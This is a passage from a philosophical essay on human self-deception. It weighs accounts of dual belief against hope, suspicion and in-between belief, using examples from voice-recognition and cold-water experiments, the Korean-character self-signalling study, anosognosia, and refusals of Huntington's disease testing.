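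Which description fits Laura better depends on whether her responses change together. Suppose that on the night Paul comes home late, she also loses interest in the holiday and would tell a friend who rang that she thinks he is seeing someone. Then her confidence that he is faithful has simply dropped. But if she would feel sick and still reassure the friend, no single level of confidence fits all her responses. Geraldine's responses seem to change together more than Schwitzgebel suggests, since on the nights when she is frightened she also accuses her son. Rowbottom claims only that shifting confidence explains some of these cases, and Geraldine's may be one of them.

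### Hope, suspicion and anxiety

Sophie Archer thinks that self-deceivers believe neither claim, and that we can describe them well enough with words we already have, such as "hope", "suspicion" and "anxiety". Laura hopes that Paul is faithful, suspects that he isn't, and is anxious about it. She can have all three attitudes at once without contradicting herself, so the static puzzle doesn't arise.

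This works well for the phone and the late return. It is less convincing for Laura's answer to her friend, because people who merely hope for something usually say that they hope for it, whereas Laura says no and feels sure. Porcher demands that Mele say what sort of state a suspicion is, and that demand applies to Archer too. Tumulty questions a more general assumption, that whenever we fail at one mental activity we must be succeeding at another. Laura may have failed to form a proper belief without forming a proper hope instead.

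Still, any detailed description of Laura would probably mention hope and suspicion, so Archer and Schwitzgebel disagree less than they might seem to. They agree that she believes neither claim but disagree about whether a few familiar words can replace the long description.

If Laura hopes that Paul is faithful, she must want him to be. But, as with the mother who stayed out of her son's room, turning over the phone makes more sense if she also wants to go on thinking that he is faithful. She could easily want both, and Schwitzgebel thinks that a person can be in between having a desire and lacking it, just as with beliefs.

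### Whether beliefs have stereotypes

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) object that most beliefs don't come with any typical behaviour. What people do because of a belief depends on everything else they believe and want. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates drank. Someone who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. Someone who believes Napoleon died on St Helena will hardly do anything about it except say so when asked. Moore and Botterill think Schwitzgebel's account looks plausible only because of examples like the beer, where most people want the same things.

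Beliefs about affairs are more like the belief about the time. One person who discovered an affair would confront Paul, another would see a lawyer, and a third would say nothing until the children had left home. In the last row of the table, Laura books a holiday. This fits a belief that Paul is faithful only if we assume that she wouldn't book one if she believed he was having an affair, but someone who knew about an affair might book a holiday to win her partner back.

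Schwitzgebel's best reply is that stereotypes also include feelings and inferences, which depend less on what a person wants than actions do. If Laura believed Paul was having an affair, a hotel receipt wouldn't surprise her much, and she would conclude that he had lied about the meeting, whatever she planned to do about the affair. Moore and Botterill would say that these reactions are effects of her belief and not what it consists in. That is a reasonable objection to Schwitzgebel's definition, but the reactions are equally good evidence of what Laura believes on either view. Whether the receipt surprises her is also better evidence than the bookings she makes.

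### Two stored beliefs

Moore and Botterill prefer representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, where it can affect reasoning and action. Schwitzgebel argues that this view suits in-between cases badly, because a mind either stores a representation or doesn't. Moore and Botterill reply, following Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, that a person may store a representation and yet be unable to access it in some circumstances. They explain different in-between cases in different ways:

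- A man has almost forgotten an old friend's name but could pick it out from a list. He still has the belief and has trouble accessing it.
- Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doesn't defend religion in debates. He has two conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings determine which of them affects him.
- Juliet consciously believes in equality, but other information, which she can't consciously access, affects her automatic reactions.

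Laura is most like Antonio. On this view she has stored both "Paul is faithful" and "Paul is having an affair". Her friend's question brings up the first, and Paul's late return brings up the second. This resembles Davidson's account of Carlos, except that the boundary between the two beliefs is a real feature of how memory works. Ordinary mistakes suggest that memory can work like this. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street ran north to south, that a railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel.

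Representationalists can also try to explain details that Schwitzgebel only describes, such as why Geraldine criticises her friend's parenting when she might be expected to avoid the subject of drugs. Psychologists have found that people feel uncomfortable when something conflicts with one of their beliefs, and that they relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest. If talk of teenagers and drugs activates two opposite beliefs in Geraldine, condemning someone else may be her way of relieving the discomfort. But Schwitzgebel made up the lunch, so it isn't evidence for any theory. And people feel this kind of discomfort when they have one belief and come across evidence against it, so Geraldine would not need a second belief to feel it.

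Schwitzgebel replies that saying someone believes both claims only causes confusion. To make sense of it, we have to add that Laura acts in some respects like a woman who trusts her partner and in others like a woman who doesn't, and after that, saying she believes both adds nothing. Schwitzgebel also points out that having a representation isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision involve representations that nobody believes. A representation becomes a belief only when it is connected widely enough with the rest of a person's thought and action, and perhaps neither of Laura's is. Something in the brain presumably explains Laura's behaviour, just as something there explains why extraverts like parties, but we don't define extraversion as having an internal switch set to "E".

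Moore and Botterill concede much of this. They accept that storing a representation of p doesn't settle whether a person really believes p, and they are comfortable with some vagueness about it. So neither they nor Schwitzgebel would insist on a yes or no about Laura. They still disagree about whether belief consists in dispositions or in the representations that cause them, and we can't tell from Laura's conduct whether she has two stored representations. A woman with a single, unstable degree of confidence could respond as Laura does in all four situations in the table. To show that Laura has a second belief, we would need evidence other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

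## Laboratory and clinical tests for two opposite beliefs

Psychologists have looked for evidence of a second, hidden belief in people whose bodies or actions seem to contradict what they sincerely say. In 1997 Mele challenged those who hold that self-deception requires two opposite beliefs to produce convincing evidence of a self-deceiver who has both. The main candidates are people who fail to recognise recordings of their own voice, people who cheat on a medical test and deny it, and patients who deny that they are paralysed.

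### Failing to recognise one's own voice

In *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) looked for self-deception using people's tendency to dislike hearing recordings of themselves. They defined self-deceivers as people who hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, are unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

Participants in Gur and Sackeim's experiments listened to fragments of speech, some in their own voice and some in other people's, and said whose voice each one was. Instruments recorded their sweating, heart rate and blood pressure as they listened, the two psychologists recalled in an interview with Radiolab (2014). When the 60 undergraduates in the first experiment misidentified a voice, their bodies often responded as if they had identified it correctly. A man might say that a recording was not of him while his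 skin responded as people's skin usually does when they recognise themselves. Gur and Sackeim concluded that such a man believed both p ("that is not my voice") and not-p ("that is my voice").

They also needed to show a motive. In a second experiment, they arranged for another 60 undergraduates to succeed or fail at a task before hearing the voices. Those who had failed were more likely to misidentify their own voice, while those who had succeeded were more likely to misidentify other people's. The idea is that people find it less pleasant to be confronted with themselves when they have just failed.

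Mele objects that a bodily response need not indicate a belief. It may take less to make a man's skin react to his own voice than to make him believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is his. Similarly, a walker can jump at a coiled hose without believing it is a snake.

The skin response may not even be specific to one's own voice. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same results with other people's voices, which according to Mele were those of acquaintances. So the response might only indicate that a voice is familiar, and someone can consistently believe that a voice is familiar and that it is not their own.

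Gibbins and Douglas also think that the evidence for a motive has other explanations. For example, failure may make people slower to say "that's me", and success may make them quicker. People who had failed would then miss their own voice more often, and those who had succeeded would more often claim someone else's. This could well be a motivated bias, but it would not require anyone to have two beliefs about the same recording.

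Sackeim and Gur object, in a published reply to Mele, that this standard of evidence is impossible to meet. They argue that if only what people say can show what they believe, nobody could ever detect a belief that someone is unaware of. They add that researchers have for decades used bodily responses to detect lies. Mele answers that bodily responses can be evidence of belief, and that he questions only what these particular responses show.

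The comparison with lie detection seems to favour Mele. An examiner who asks a suspect about a robbery can usually assume that the suspect knows whether he did it, and uses the bodily response to find out which answer he believes. In the voice study, we cannot assume that the listener has any belief about the voice besides the one he states, because the experiment is supposed to establish that he does. As Mele notes, Sackeim himself granted in 1988 that it was unclear whether the responses demonstrated belief.

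Sackeim and Gur also argue that people could not turn away from threatening information unless they recognised, at some level, that it was threatening. This is a good reason to think that something in the listener responds to the voice before he denies that it is his. But he might respond to an unpleasant familiarity and stop listening before he has worked out why the voice is familiar. Sackeim and Gur accept that some self-deception works like this, with the person stopping just short of the unwelcome belief. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the people in their experiment formed that belief.

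More recent measurements have the same limitation. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a study in which people sweated most when actively deceiving someone, least when telling the truth, and an intermediate amount when uncertain how well they had performed. The researchers interpret the intermediate level as an unconscious trace of deception. However, people may find it mildly stressful to make a claim they are unsure of, which could produce the same response even if they had no hidden belief.

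### Cheating on a test of one's own heart

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, measured behaviour instead of bodily reactions. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. The experimenters then told the students that people are born with one of two types of heart, that one type goes with a shorter and less healthy life, and that exercise raises or lowers a person's tolerance for cold depending on which type they have. They told some students that lasting longer after exercise was a sign of the healthier heart, and others that giving up sooner was. The students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

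In both groups, students' times tended to change in the direction that meant good news. Exercise or practice alone could not explain this, because times got longer in one group and shorter in the other after the same exercise.

In the story the students had heard, the type of heart affects the time, but the time has no effect on the heart. The time also stops being evidence of heart type once someone controls it. Suppose that half of all people have the good type, and that 80 per cent of them last longer after exercise, compared with 20 per cent of those with the bad type. Someone who lasts longer without trying then has an 80 per cent chance of having a good heart. But someone who would have made himself last longer with either type of heart learns nothing about his heart from doing so, and his chance of having a good one is still 50 per cent.

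Most of the students denied having tried to change their time. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, report that a significant minority admitted it and were pessimistic about their hearts. These students could see that their result was worthless as evidence, and may even have taken their need to cheat as a bad sign. Someone who sincerely denied trying could accept the same result as good news.

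Quattrone and Tversky argue that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their time, and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. On this interpretation, p is "I did not try" rather than "I have a healthy heart". The students' only reason to doubt that their hearts were healthy was a cover story, and most of them probably did have healthy hearts.

Mele accepts that the students tried to change their times, and that most of those who denied it were sincere. He disputes only that they must have believed, at some level, that they were trying. A student's desire for a healthy heart and his belief that a longer time would be a sign of one explain why he kept his arm in the water, and a further belief that he was trying to last longer adds nothing to the explanation. Mele compares him to a woman who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her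 if she were a successful lawyer. She may believe that she is going only because she wants to practise law, and have no hidden belief about her real reason.

On this account the deniers can still be self-deceived. The wish for good news leads them to change their times and to believe falsely that they have not done so on purpose. Some intentionalists could accept this too. Talbott agrees with Mele that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

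Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that motivation cannot explain as much as Mele claims. They argue that the students manufactured evidence as well as interpreting it favourably. Manufacturing it required something in them to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they were pretending to last.

The students may not have aimed at a particular time, which weakens this objection. When the pain becomes hard to bear, a student who hopes to last longer can put up with it for a little more time without working out when he would otherwise have stopped. A student who hopes to give up sooner can focus on the pain and find it unbearable earlier. Even if something in these students did register their natural limit, we would need a further argument that they believed anything about it, as we did with the skin responses.

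Quattrone and Tversky also suggest that because people think of pain thresholds as involuntary, the students could easily suppose that they had not changed theirs on purpose. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) propose that people deceive themselves by acting to change a result and then treating it as something they merely observed. They tested this in four experiments in which people tracked a dot, and found that it depends on the situation being vague enough for people to see their own action either way. If so, the students may have deceived themselves without a hidden belief, because nothing forced them to decide whether they had stopped at their limit or a few seconds after it.

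The students' behaviour gives clearer evidence of what they wanted than of what they believed. A longer time in the water could not improve anyone's heart, so they seem to have been acting partly to get good news. They also wanted to be healthy, since otherwise the news would not have been good.

### Paying for good news

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec have turned this idea into a mathematical model called self-signalling. People cannot directly observe some of the things they care about in themselves, so they infer them from their own actions, as they would with someone else. This gives them a reason to choose actions that would be good signs. In the model, the value of an action is the value of its outcome plus λ times the value of the news it gives, where λ is the weight the person puts on good news.

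Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three kinds of belief. A deep belief guides what someone does and says, a stated belief is what they say, and an experienced belief is what they conclude and feel after hearing themselves say it. Their example is a doctoral student who had nothing to show for six years of work but announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend joked that she would never finish it, she threw her sherry at him. She may have convinced herself by saying it, or she may have known she was unlikely to finish and said it without feeling convinced.

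They tested the model on 85 students at Princeton who could not read Korean. Each student looked at 100 Korean characters and judged whether each one looked more male or more female. An answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group counted as correct and earned 2 cents. The students then went through the same characters in a new order, guessing whether each one would be male or female before they saw and classified it. Correct guesses and correct classifications each earned 2 cents, and nobody received feedback until the end.

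The psychologists also offered $40 bonuses to the three students who classified most accurately in one group and the three who guessed most accurately in the other. Guessing was pure luck, and classifying a character to match a guess did not make the guess correct. It could only help students feel that they were guessing well, and they risked losing 2 cents if the classification was wrong.

The table shows how the second classification compared with the student's guess and with the first classification.

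| Bonus for | Both classifications matched the guess | Changed the classification to match the guess | Changed the classification so that it no longer matched | Kept the classification and admitted a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying well | 42.2% | 18.3% | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Guessing well | 43.8% | 23.4% | 8.6% | 24.3% |

People sometimes change their minds about an ambiguous shape, so changes away from the guess give a rough measure of ordinary inconsistency. Changes towards the guess exceeded changes away from it by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifying and by 14.8 points when it was for guessing. Some students may have repeated the answer they had just given, but that would not explain why the gap was so much larger when the bonus was for guessing.

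Compared with the first round, confidence in classifications that matched the guess rose most among students who matched about 65 per cent of their guesses. The 30 most biased students matched 76 per cent on average, and were no more confident overall than students with no significant bias. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec did not measure awareness directly, but they suggest that these students noticed that their success was too good to be true.

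The model can explain why someone would keep giving an answer that no longer convinces them. Suppose a student has guessed "male" and the character looks plainly female. Let c be the value to her of classifying it correctly and a the value of having guessed correctly. If she always confirms her guesses, she learns nothing from saying "male" again, and is left with a 0.5 chance of having guessed right. Saying "female" would reduce that chance to zero. So by saying "male" she gives up c but preserves hope worth 0.5 × a, weighted by λ. She will say it if λ × 0.5 × a is greater than c, which means λ must be greater than 2c/a. If a is five times c, λ only has to be above 0.4. The doctoral student might be in a similar position. She might keep saying "I will finish", though it does little to reassure her, because she would find "I won't finish" all too believable.

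This is a useful explanation of how an avowal could differ from conviction, but the experiment does not show that anyone held two opposite beliefs. The first classification records what a student thought earlier, and the characters were so ambiguous that students typically agreed on them only 60 to 65 per cent of the time. A student who called a character female in the first round may really have thought it looked male in the second. The most biased students also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec interpret as suppressing the evidence. If they suppressed it by barely looking at the character, they may have had no deep belief about the character.

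### Patients who deny a paralysis

Some people who lose the use of one side of their body after a stroke do not seem to know it, a condition called anosognosia. Neil Levy argued in 2009 that in some of these patients, anosognosia is a form of self-deception that meets the dual-belief requirement. Porcher sets out the argument and rejects it.

One patient, Esmerelda, told the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran that she could use her left arm, which was paralysed. When he asked her to point at him with it and it did not move, she said she had severe arthritis in her shoulder. Another patient, Mrs Dodds, made clapping movements with only her right hand and insisted she was clapping. Here p is "my arm works" and not-p is "my arm is paralysed".

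Levy counts a case of this kind as self-deception if the patient believes that the limb is healthy but also believes or strongly suspects that it is badly impaired, and if this second attitude disturbs the patient and motivates the first. Evidence that patients believe the limb is healthy is easy to find. Ramachandran offered three patients a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task, with a larger prize for the two-handed one. In 19 trials they almost always chose the two-handed task. He concluded that they either had no hidden knowledge of their paralysis or could not use it when making this choice.

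Levy relies on several findings to support the unwelcome belief, and Porcher has an answer to each:

- Doctors can sometimes relieve the condition for a short time by running cold or warm water into the patient's ear. Some patients then acknowledge the paralysis and seem to recognise that they were aware of it all along. Porcher replies that this may be hindsight, and that the brain might represent the damage without the patient believing anything about it.
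- A patient with neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side, saw drawings of two houses. One had flames on the side that she neglected. She said that the houses looked the same, but reliably chose the one that was not burning as the one she would prefer to live in. Porcher points out that neglect is a different condition, and that people can use information in a forced choice without believing it.
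- One patient failed to tie her shoelaces and later said that she had tied them. Another said that his paralysed arm was stronger than his good one. Ramachandran and Levy think that such exaggerated claims betray an unwelcome thought that the patient is fighting off. Porcher thinks that the patients may simply have been making things up, as Mrs Dodds did about clapping.
- With gentle prompting, some patients eventually admit that the arm is weak or paralysed. Porcher replies that they may only just have found out. He adds that they seem untroubled when they admit it, which fits badly with Levy's requirement that the hidden belief should disturb them.

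Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a case that provides stronger evidence from neglect. A patient with neglect had to say whether a target was present on a screen. When it was on his neglected side, he said there was no target, but he answered much faster than when there was none, and about as fast as when he detected targets on his good side. He seems to have stopped searching because he had found it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that the speed of his answer indicated that a target was present, even though he said there was none.

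This is better evidence than the burning house, because the patient's quick denial makes little sense unless something in him had detected the target. But it could have done so without the patient believing the target was there. In blindsight, people who think they are blind can identify objects better than by guessing, and Mele takes this to suggest that people can see something without believing that they see it. The patient also had no obvious reason to want the screen to be empty.

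It is also unclear whether patients like Esmerelda deny their paralysis because they wish they were not paralysed. Most cases of this kind follow damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body, but people paralysed on the right have just as much reason for that wish. Doctors may miss denial in some of them, because damage to the left side of the brain often affects speech. Still, the difference suggests that a wish is at most part of the explanation.

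Porcher's general objection is that a pair of opposite beliefs would explain nothing, so a more detailed description would be better here, as with Laura. This objection is too strong, because two beliefs could explain a good deal if we knew when each was active, but Levy has not told us when each is. He also allows the second attitude to be a strong suspicion, and Mele can readily accept that someone believes one thing while suspecting another.

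Levy's patients are less useful to him because their behaviour differs from Ellen's and Nicole's. Ellen's behaviour counts against what she says, but when Ramachandran's patients chose tasks, their choices agreed with what they said. Apart from a few odd remarks and late admissions, there is little sign that they were acting on the truth.

### A result that would show a hidden belief

Mele uses an example to illustrate how hard it is to show that someone holds two opposite beliefs at once. A woman sets her watch a few minutes fast to help her be punctual. Weeks later, someone asks her the time, and she looks at the watch and says "11:10". If asked whether the watch is accurate, she will say that it is fast. This answer does not show that she believed both that it was 11:10 and that it was not when she gave the time, because the question may have reminded her that the watch was fast. Similarly,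 a patient's admission of paralysis after some coaxing does not show that the patient believed it beforehand.

The evidence therefore has to come from a single moment and show more than a suspicion of not-p. Ramachandran's choice of tasks could be adapted to provide it. Suppose a two-handed task pays $10, a one-handed task pays $3, and failure pays nothing. A patient who is sure she can do the one-handed task should choose the two-handed task if she is more than 30 per cent confident that her left arm works. If the one-handed task pays $8, she should choose the two-handed task only if she is more than 80 per cent confident. A patient who believes that her arm works but suspects that it doesn't, and is 70 per cent confident that it works, would switch to the one-handed task as its prize rose. A patient who still chose the two-handed task when the other paid $8 would have at most a slight suspicion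 that her arm doesn't work, unless she also had a separate belief that it doesn't.

We could look for that belief by watching how she picks up a tray of glasses while making these choices. Suppose the best grip is at one end if both arms work and in the middle if only one does, and the two mistakes would be equally bad. She would have reason to grip the middle only if she was more than 50 per cent confident that her arm was paralysed. If she gripped the middle every time, while choosing the harder task at $8 and saying that her arm was fine, no single degree of confidence would fit everything she did.

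The grip could still be a habit she had picked up since the stroke. We could test this by loading the tray unevenly, so that a person with one working arm would have to hold it somewhere new. A habit would take time to adjust, but a belief that her left arm did not work should let her adjust straight away, because she could combine it with what she knows about trays. If she moved her hand to the right place at the first attempt and still bet on her left arm, it would be hard to deny that she believed both that the arm worked and that it did not.

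## Wanting it true or wanting to believe it: refusing a Huntington's test

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, mental decline and psychiatric problems, and people die about 20 years after it starts. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the faulty gene. Since 1993 a blood test has shown conclusively whether someone carries it, except in a few borderline cases. Doctors can treat some of the symptoms but cannot yet slow the disease, and most people at risk never take the test.

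Suppose Helen's father has Huntington's and she has not taken the test. Here p is "I do not carry the gene" and not-p is "I carry it". Researchers have asked many real people in her position what they believe, examined them for signs of the disease, and recorded how they live.

### What people at risk say and do

In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) used a study that followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. All of them knew they were at risk, and none had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months they answered questions, including one that asked them to rate their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. A clinician also examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the result.

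About 7 per cent took the test during the study, and about 5 per cent did so before they showed any signs. Cost doesn't seem to have deterred many people. The laboratory charged $200 to $300. Only 20 per cent called the expense an important reason for not testing, whereas 60 per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

Later British figures are higher, partly because, unlike the North American study, they include people who took the test when young. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) counted 9,407 tests between 1993 and 2014, and estimated that 17.4 per cent of British adults at 50 per cent risk had taken one. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) still puts the share who decline at more than 75 per cent. Not everyone without a result has refused the test, since some don't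 know that a relative has the disease.

In the North American study, people with few or no signs of the disease put their chance of carrying the gene at about 40 per cent on average. As signs accumulated, the true chance approached 100 per cent, but the average estimate rose to just over 50. Among people whose clinician was at least 99 per cent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

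Oster and colleagues regard these answers as too optimistic, but most of them could be honest mistakes. The longer people go without symptoms, the less likely they are to carry the gene. By the study's estimates, someone with no symptoms has a risk of about 49 per cent in their late twenties and 37 per cent in their early forties. The average participant was 42, and at that age someone who had noticed nothing wrong should have answered about 40 per cent. People with clear signs may not have noticed them either, because Huntington's can damage awareness of one's own symptoms, the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Oster and colleagues allow for unnoticed symptoms, but they base their estimate of how often people notice symptoms on people who know they carry the gene and are probably more watchful. The answers of "no chance" are harder to excuse, because even a 42-year-old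 with no symptoms has no grounds for ruling out the gene.

The study also recorded life choices. The table compares three groups with people who had tested negative. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the chance of the event within a year, adjusted for age, sex and education.

| Event | Untested, no signs | Untested, marked signs | Know they carry the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (own or partner's, under 40) | +6.2 | +6.0 | +20.0 |
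| Divorce | +0.8 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Retirement | −0.7 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Major financial change | +0.2 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Change in recreation | −4.8 | +1.0 | +11.7 |

People who know they carry the gene retire earlier, rearrange their finances and change how they spend their free time. They also seem more likely to have children, perhaps because they don't want to wait, but this comparison included few people. Untested people live much like those who have tested negative. Even those with marked signs, who have a greater than 90 per cent chance of carrying the gene, do so, although they retire somewhat earlier. The pregnancy figure for the group with marked signs is too imprecise to draw much from, but across all five events the group is clearly closer to people without the gene than to known carriers.

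If Helen is typical, she declines the test like someone who fears bad news but plans her retirement like someone who expects none. Ellen's avoidance counted against what she said about her marks. Helen's avoidance also counts against a hopeful avowal, but her plans fit it. Her revealed attitude, the belief we would infer from her conduct alone, therefore depends on which conduct we look at.

The two kinds of conduct don't require opposite beliefs, however. As with Ellen, a suspicion is enough to explain avoidance, and Helen openly admits that she is at risk. Nor do her plans show that she believes p. If she puts her risk at 50 per cent, and would mind retiring too early at least as much as retiring too late, it makes sense for her to plan for a healthy life. Oster and colleagues point out that at a risk of 90 per cent, retiring too early would have to be nine times as bad as retiring too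 late. They also asked 300 members of the public which mistake they would rather make, and opinion on retirement split evenly. But people who believe their risk is 50 per cent don't need a ninefold difference, so their plans are roughly what we should expect from their stated beliefs. We still need to explain why those beliefs barely change as the signs get worse.

### What hope is worth

Oster and colleagues explain the beliefs, the plans and the refusals with one model, adapted from the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. In this model people suffer from a bad event twice, when they dread it and when it happens. An untested person can reduce the dread by being more hopeful than the evidence warrants, but will then make plans that turn out badly if the disease comes. Someone who has tested positive can no longer be hopeful.

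Here is how the trade might work for Helen, using made-up numbers. Suppose that being ill would lower her well-being by 100 units, and that dread lowers it by 0.3 times whatever loss she expects. If she believes her risk is 0.5, she loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units to dread. If she can bring herself to believe it is 0.1, she loses only 3, a gain of 12. Suppose also that she will lose another 10 units by planning for a healthy life if she turns out to be ill. At her true risk of 0.5, that is an expected loss of 5, so she comes out ahead by 7.

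The test would save her from making the wrong plans, but it would leave her with dread of 30 if the result was positive and none if it was negative, which averages 15 again. By taking it, she would give up a gain of 12 to avoid a loss of 5, so she is better off declining even if the test is free.

Now suppose a treatment would reduce her loss from the illness by 40 if she had the gene and started early, but she can't start without a test result. By declining the test she gives up 0.5 × 40 = 20 in expectation, much more than the 7 she gains from hope, so she is now better off taking the test. A positive result would also frighten her less, because her loss from the illness would now be 60.

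Such a treatment may be coming. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the American regulator has agreed to review a gene therapy that surgeons deliver directly into the brain, and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. In a three-year analysis summarised by the CHDI Foundation (2026), the disease progressed 75 per cent more slowly in treated patients than in similar patients outside the trial. Nobody yet knows whether the therapy would help people who have no symptoms. In *A glimmer of hope in the treatment of Huntington's disease*, the Huntington's Disease Association, a British charity, tells people that the research should not influence their decision about testing. But Huntington's Disease News' *It's Time for a New Huntington's Disease Genetic Testing Option* describes a 2019 study in which the main reason people gave for not testing was that they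 could do little to stop the disease. If that is their real reason, many more should take the test once they can do something about the disease.

The model also explains why people become more likely to test as signs appear. Let r be the true risk, D the dread of someone who knows they will be ill, L the cost to them of having planned for health, and C the trouble of taking the test. For people who have persuaded themselves that they are not at risk, testing is worth

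r × (L − D) − C.

If D is greater than L, as in Helen's case, a person will never test. If L is greater, testing becomes more worthwhile as the risk rises. With D at 30, L at 40 and C at 7, the test is worth −2 at a risk of 0.5 and +2 at a risk of 0.9. Eventually a person may have no hope left to protect. Of the people in the study who acknowledged having symptoms, 30 per cent had taken the test, and in another study 75 per cent of people who noticed symptoms before testing went on to have it. Those who tested may also have wanted proof for a disability claim.

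This model explains well who tests and when, but it describes people's beliefs less well. In the simplest version, Helen should tell herself that she has no risk until the evidence against her is strong, whereas most people put their risk near 40 or 50 per cent. The model also leaves out people who find uncertainty itself hard to bear. When British clinics recorded why people took the test, 70.5 per cent said they wanted to reduce uncertainty. Someone who took the test more recently, whose account appears in the review by Hensman Moss and colleagues, compared not knowing to a rain cloud overhead.

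A version of the dynamic puzzle also arises here. Helen would need to use her true risk of 0.5 to work out that a belief of 0.1 is worth having, and then she would know that 0.1 was wrong. Oster and colleagues answer that "choosing" a belief need not describe what goes on in anyone's mind, and that people may just ignore unwelcome signs. That removes the puzzle, but it weakens their claim that people who avoid the test are not making a mistake. If Helen ignores a tremor because it frightens her, she has not weighed her peace of mind against her plans, and we can't assume that she is better off for ignoring it.

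### Two desires that usually go together

In the model, Helen gains from believing p whether or not p is true. Philosophers disagree about what self-deceivers want, and the model is closest to Dana Nelkin's 2002 view that they want to believe p. Funkhouser defended a similar view in 2005. He allows that self-deceivers usually also want p to be true, but thinks they don't have to. His main evidence is avoidance. If Nicole mostly cared whether Tony was faithful, she would drive past Rachel's house and find out. Funkhouser even thinks there are "indifferent" self-deceivers, who talk themselves into their friends' opinions without caring whether those opinions are true.

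Pedrini replies that people want to believe p because they want p to be true. If a drug could convince you for an afternoon that you were a brilliant mathematician, you might take it out of curiosity, with no wish to be one. You would then want only the belief. But self-deceivers work hard to show that p is true. They ring their friends at night to explain why an unhappy relationship is really a happy one. Pedrini thinks a desire for the belief alone would not explain this effort. Nicole may stay away from the house because she is afraid of what might be true, so her detour doesn't show that she is indifferent to the truth.

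The argument from effort is weaker than it looks. Without the drug, people can't decide to believe something; they need what seem to them to be reasons. So a person who wanted only the belief would also have to argue for it. Pedrini considers this objection and answers that self-deceivers treat their beliefs as being about the world, not as moods to bring on. That is probably how it seems to Nicole, but she may not know what drives her reasoning.

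Huntington's separates the two desires better, because Helen can't do anything about her genes. The mother's wish for her son to be free of cannabis gave her a reason to look in his room, but Helen's wish to be free of the gene gives her no reason to take or refuse the test, at least until there is a treatment. If she refuses out of dread, she is acting on a desire about her own state of mind. This supports Funkhouser's claim that such desires can control what people avoid.

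But it does not show that she wants to believe p. A test would give her about an even chance of believing p on the best possible evidence. In Britain, 54.8 per cent of people tested at 50 per cent risk learned that they did not carry the gene. If she cared only about believing p, the test would be a reasonable risk. She seems to care more about avoiding the belief that not-p, and people who say they prefer uncertainty want to hold neither belief. Pedrini suggests that fear of pain may be more basic to self-deception than any desire, and this fits Helen better than a desire to believe. Pedrini is also right that the result would not frighten her if she didn't mind being ill. Bad news would hurt because she wants p to be true, and she stays away from the test to avoid that hurt.

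Economists face the same difficulty. Oster and colleagues compare their model with one by Guy Mayraz, in which people's beliefs are biased towards what they want to be true. The two models make very similar predictions about Huntington's. Mayraz's is less able to explain why people who are already sure take the test, and it has to assume a higher cost of testing. These differences slightly favour the view that people believe what it benefits them to believe. We could learn more from Helen's refusal if there were an effective early treatment, because her wish to be well would then give her a strong reason to test. If she understood this and still refused, we could conclude that at that moment she cared more about her peace of mind than about being well.

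### The jealous husband

Twisted self-deception seems to support Funkhouser's view that self-deceivers want to believe p, rather than want p to be true. John is convinced, on poor evidence, that his wife is having an affair, though he certainly doesn't want her to be having one. Funkhouser's view can explain both John and Nicole in the same way, whereas the alternative needs a separate explanation for John, based on fear.

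Pedrini objects that this unity doesn't explain much. We still have to ask why John would want a belief that makes him miserable, and the answer will probably concern his marriage. Perhaps he thinks a good marriage depends on fidelity and is convinced that few couples manage it, so he wants to find out whether his own has failed too. Or perhaps having his gloomy view of marriage confirmed would calm him. He wants the belief for what it does for him only in the second case.

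John's case is also a problem for the hopeful-expectations model, in which nobody believes anything gloomier than the evidence warrants. With Helen's numbers, raising the believed risk from 0.1 to 0.5 would add 12 in dread and improve nobody's plans if the true risk was 0.1. Mele's appeal to error costs, which can explain a jealous husband's suspicions, accounts for John's case better.

As with Helen, we can ask what John would do if someone offered him proof. If he wanted to believe in the affair, he should avoid evidence of his wife's innocence, as Helen avoids evidence that she will be ill. But jealous husbands are better known for searching phones and pockets, which looks more like a wish not to be fooled than a wish to believe the worst. Funkhouser would have a stronger case if John searched only where he expected to find something incriminating, and refused to talk to the colleague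 who could account for his wife's evenings. Some jealous people probably behave one way and some the other, so twisted self-deception doesn't give general support to either theory.

### Refusing openly, and the right not to know

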